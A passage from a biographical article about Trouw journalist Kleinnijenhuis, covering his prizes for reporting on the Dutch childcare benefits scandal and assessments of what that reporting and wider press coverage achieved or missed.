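The dispute then moved from privacy law to racism. In March 2022 PwC reported on a manual for the analysts who screened tax returns. Marnix van Rij, the junior finance minister, called passages in it unacceptable and discriminatory but saw no racism in the sense of a racial ideology. On 23 April *Trouw* published an interview by Kleinnijenhuis and R. Goudsmit with Rabin Baldewsingh, the government's national coordinator against discrimination and racism, who said that the tax authority had to acknowledge "institutional racism". A month later the newspaper *Het Parool* reported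 that Van Rij was prepared to acknowledge it in part of the service. In a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën (2022) accepted that official procedures can disadvantage people because of their ethnic origin even when nobody intends it. Baldewsingh was one of several critics, so the change cannot be credited to the interview alone.

Baldewsingh made the demand, and it is not evidence of Kleinnijenhuis's own views. Kleinnijenhuis has published no opinion on automated decisions or artificial intelligence, and he gave no general view of government secrecy in his November 2019 article about Snel.

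The Baldewsingh interview is the last dated article that can be attributed to Kleinnijenhuis, and there is no public record of his post in 2025 and 2026. *Trouw* has continued to cover the scandal. On 27 January 2026 it reported, based on new documents, that officials had knowingly broken the law by not telling parents why they were suspected of fraud. Parents and their lawyers were still not receiving the information they were entitled to, more than seven years after the paper's first stories about incomplete court files. Hakkenes (2026) wrote that article, but one story by a colleague does not show that Kleinnijenhuis has left the subject or the newspaper.

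## Prizes and judgements of the reporting

Kleinnijenhuis has won at least three journalism prizes, all shared. One was a De Loep for the Paradise Papers, and he won the other two, a Tegel and Villamedia's Journalist of the Year award, with Pieter Klein. Their work on the benefits scandal was also a finalist for De Loep 2019 but did not win.

### The prizes

VVOJ presented the Paradise Papers prize, for work published in 2017, in Amsterdam in April 2018. The jury used three new categories that year, according to VVOJ (2018). Kleinnijenhuis and his six co-winners won in the category for *opsporende* (detective) journalism, which The Brussels Times' *De Tijd and Knack journalists win an award for their investigative work* describes as work that brings violations to light.

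Klein and Kleinnijenhuis won De Tegel, one of the leading Dutch journalism awards, in the investigation category for their reporting on abuses at the Benefits division in 2019. They received it on Monday 8 June 2020 in the Central Library in The Hague. Veerkamp (2020) reports in *Dit zijn de winnaars van De Tegels* that news of their win had come out before the ceremony, and lists the winners without the juries' reasons.

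From 101 entries for 2019, the De Loep jury picked three finalists in the category for *controlerende* journalism, which scrutinises those in power. It did not choose Klein and Kleinnijenhuis as winners, but it praised their craft, persistence and impact in VVOJ's *Juryrapport Loep 2019*, dated 25 September 2020, and called the scandal the affair of the year. The jury wrote that they had shown how the tax authority ruined people without justification while the responsible politicians did nothing.

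Bette Dam won the prize. She had given up her post as a correspondent in Afghanistan to search for the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and wrote a book about the search. When it announced the prize, the jury mentioned that the international press had reported her revelations. It did not say why the other two finalists lost.

In its report for 2021, the De Loep jury said it had considered work on the scandal for the third year in a row, and one Flemish member joked that Dutch reporters were lucky to have such an affair. The two newsrooms' 2020 and 2021 entries did not become finalists. VVOJ's five-year tally lists one nomination for RTL, which must be the one for 2019.

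Villamedia has chosen a Journalist of the Year since 2006. According to TVgids.nl, Klein and Kleinnijenhuis won the award before Tim Hofman, who received it for his work in 2022. TVgids.nl does not give the year they won or the jury's reasons.

### What the reporting achieved

In 2020, the De Loep jury wrote that people who followed the news saw the consequences of investigative journalism almost every day, including ministers forced to resign and a tax authority "mercilessly" exposed. Snel's resignation three weeks after Kleinnijenhuis's November 2019 story fits that description. But the jury's task was to judge journalism, and other people had worked on the case for longer.

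More than 25,000 members of the opinion panel of the television programme *EenVandaag* voted on the political achievement of 2019 and chose the exposure of the benefits scandal, according to Lubbe (2019), in *De Politieke Prestatie van 2019*. The MPs Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten collected the prize on 16 December, two days before Snel resigned. Only politicians could win the prize, so the vote does not rank the MPs above the reporters, but it does show how closely the public already associated the affair with Omtzigt and Leijten.

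The National Ombudsman had been warning about the allowances since their first year. *Tussen Ambitie en Uitvoering* (van Atteveldt, Roozendaal and colleagues, 2024), a study of thirty years of media, politics and social security, traces those warnings and the response to them. In 2006 the Ombudsman received 3,323 complaints about the tax authority, up from 1,330 the year before, and about half concerned the new housing and healthcare allowances. In 2008 the Ombudsman, Alex Brenninkmeijer, told MPs that there would be more trouble, because people were receiving large advances and not everyone would keep the careful records needed to justify them.

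Many MPs disliked the message. A Christian Democrat worried that the Ombudsman was becoming an activist, and a member of the right-wing PVV said the public wanted stricter enforcement of the rules. The Socialist Party defended the Ombudsman. His office criticised the service again in 2010 and 2015. In 2015 it said there were still many complaints after nine years and blamed automated systems that left little room for individual cases.

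The Ombudsman's report on CAF 11 appeared in August 2017, more than a year before *Trouw*'s first known stories on the affair, and the parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, had by then won twice in court. The reporters therefore did not discover the injustice to these parents, but they showed that senior officials had approved it, that the tax authority had evidence of similar trouble in other CAF cases, and that Snel had kept this from parliament. In March 2020 the government's audit service confirmed that allowances had also been stopped carelessly outside the case the Ombudsman had described.

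The strict rule on repayment ended through parents' appeals in court. As late as 2018, the Council of State held that a parent had no right to any allowance because €190 of a childcare bill of €17,062, about 1 percent, was unpaid. In April 2019 it ruled that the tax authority could no longer reclaim the whole allowance over a small unpaid part, and in October it decided that the law allowed proportionate repayment. Both rulings came before the November story, and there is no evidence that press coverage influenced the judges.

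Van Atteveldt and colleagues credit the media with helping to bring the scandal to light. They explain the timing by what they call media logic, in which news organisations favour conflict and politicians adapt their behaviour to get coverage. A complaint about the allowances made news for a day and then disappeared if no political fight followed. MPs had asked about reclaims since 2010, but ministers replied that they could not discuss individual cases, that parents were responsible for their own affairs, or that parents could appeal. Governing parties accepted those answers.

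That changed when Omtzigt, whose party was in government, kept asking questions and the newsrooms kept supplying documents that contradicted the answers. Newspapers only occasionally presented the allowance rules as too harsh before 2019, but did so often from that year on. The study's counts rest on keyword searches, so they measure how often subjects appeared together. They cannot separate the effect of *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws from that of the MPs, the courts or the committee under Piet Hein Donner, which Snel appointed in May 2019.

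After Snel left, the parliamentary inquiry's December 2020 report led Labour leader Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, to withdraw as his party's lead candidate on 14 January 2021. The government fell the next day and widened the existing compensation scheme.

The result was less satisfactory for the parents. On 11 October 2021, Kleinnijenhuis and B. Zuidervaart reported in *Trouw* that the Ombudsman was raising the alarm about the handling of the affair, which was breaking statutory deadlines. Van Atteveldt and colleagues at the Vrije Universiteit cite that article. The Kleinnijenhuis they cite is the journalist, not the communication scholar of the same name at their university. The compensation scheme also paid people who were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The reporting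 helped create the pressure for compensation, but the government designed and ran the scheme.

### Did the press notice too late?

Van Atteveldt and colleagues write that the media, like parliament and the courts, missed chances to correct the government. They say that reports from 2007 onwards about growing problems at the tax authority at first received little or no attention, because no effective political action followed.

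Their own examples do not fully support the charge. *De Telegraaf* reported in December 2006 that thousands of people were still not receiving the right housing or healthcare allowance, and about twenty articles followed the Ombudsman's annual report a few months later. In March 2008 *Trouw* published a piece that sided with Brenninkmeijer and argued that the government should treat citizens as allies. A month earlier, Gjalt Jellesma, who chaired an association of parents with children in childcare, had warned in *Algemeen Dagblad* that if parents claimed for more days than they used, the tax authority would pursue them and not the childminding agency, and that the bill could run to many thousands of euros. The tax authority later pursued parents in the same way when its doubts concerned the agency.

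Newspapers thus had much of the story early, but in pieces. They rarely returned to it or asked whether the complaints had a common cause in the law.

The criticism is aimed at the media as a whole. It applies to Kleinnijenhuis only in that his newspaper's disclosures began more than a year after the Ombudsman's report on CAF 11. *Trouw* then stayed with the subject for years, which the study found other media had not done.

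### Did earlier coverage encourage the harsh policy?

A more serious criticism is that the press helped create the climate in which the scandal happened. The study found that waves of news about benefit fraud often involved foreigners or Dutch people with a migration background. Readers could easily conclude that fraud was deliberate and that these groups committed most of it, although in most cases people had made mistakes or broken minor rules.

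In April 2008 the consumer programme *Radar* asked what childminding agencies did for fees of up to €130 a month per child. Two months later the junior education minister, Sharon Dijksma, referred to the broadcast in a letter to parliament. She argued that in some arrangements the parents, the childminder and the agency all gained financially, so nobody had an interest in checking the others. The explanatory notes to a bill reforming childminding then repeated this passage word for word, but left out the reference to *Radar*. In August *De Telegraaf* reported that parents could go on holiday without their children and still claim the allowance, and MPs from two parties put questions to ministers, although another MP had raised much the same point in March.

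The largest wave came in 2013, over the Bulgarian fraud case. Journalists and MPs shared an anger that centred more on the responsible minister's position than on the flaws in the system. Van Atteveldt and colleagues consider it "not unlikely" that the resulting climate contributed to the Benefits division's harsh enforcement.

The evidence does not support a stronger conclusion. The researchers used only public sources, so they could not see whether officials had acted on what they read in the papers. They also found that the tax authority had taken its all-or-nothing approach to repayment from the beginning, years before the Bulgarian case, so coverage did not create the rule, though it may have made officials keener to apply it. The parliamentary inquiry that commissioned the study also emphasised other causes. The first conclusion of its final report, the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens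 en recht* (2024), is that wrong choices in making, applying and amending the law laid the basis for much of the misery.

Some of the fraud was also real, and newspapers had good reason to report it. In October 2008, *Trouw* ran a short item about two arrests in a case of suspected fraud by childminding agencies in Breda. The study objects to the overall picture that hundreds of such items created when almost nobody wrote about the parents who had done nothing wrong. This criticism is not directed at Kleinnijenhuis, whose known work on the allowances began five years after the Bulgarian case and supplied the missing side of the story.

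### The staff of the Benefits division

Two weeks after the government fell, the columnist Verburgt (2021) complained in *Komt er dan niemand op voor de hardwerkende ambtenaar van de kinderopvangtoeslag?* that nobody had heard from the thousand or so employees who carried out the childcare benefit policy, even though they were being accused of hostility and racist language. Ministers, MPs, judges and senior officials had all been able to give their side in public. Verburgt had run large organisations and had seldom met staff who disliked their clients, so he expected an investigation to find a few bad teams at most. He argued that the hard line was policy and that someone high in the organisation had decided to select people by nationality.

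Some people had in fact spoken up for them. The Tweede Kamer's *Ten onrechte ingevorderde kinderopvangtoeslagen* (2019) records a debate on 4 December 2019 in which an MP said that many tax officials had been unhappy with the methods and had told their managers so, and that some of them were sitting in the public gallery. The MP asked why their objections had changed nothing. Superiors had also ignored a warning from another employee, Sandra Palmen, whose memo became public in October 2020, three months before Verburgt's column.

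Verburgt was writing about the whole public debate and did not mention Kleinnijenhuis. The two hardly differ on the main point, since the stories about the fraud management team held senior officials responsible rather than caseworkers. Verburgt relied on his experience of other organisations and quoted nobody from the Benefits division.

His complaint is still partly fair to make about reporting that depends on leaked papers. Minutes and action plans record what managers knew and decided, but they show little about how a caseworker experienced refusing a parent's claim, or what the caseworker would have risked by objecting. The reporters kept their inside sources anonymous, so readers could not tell whether any of these insiders had handled parents' files themselves.
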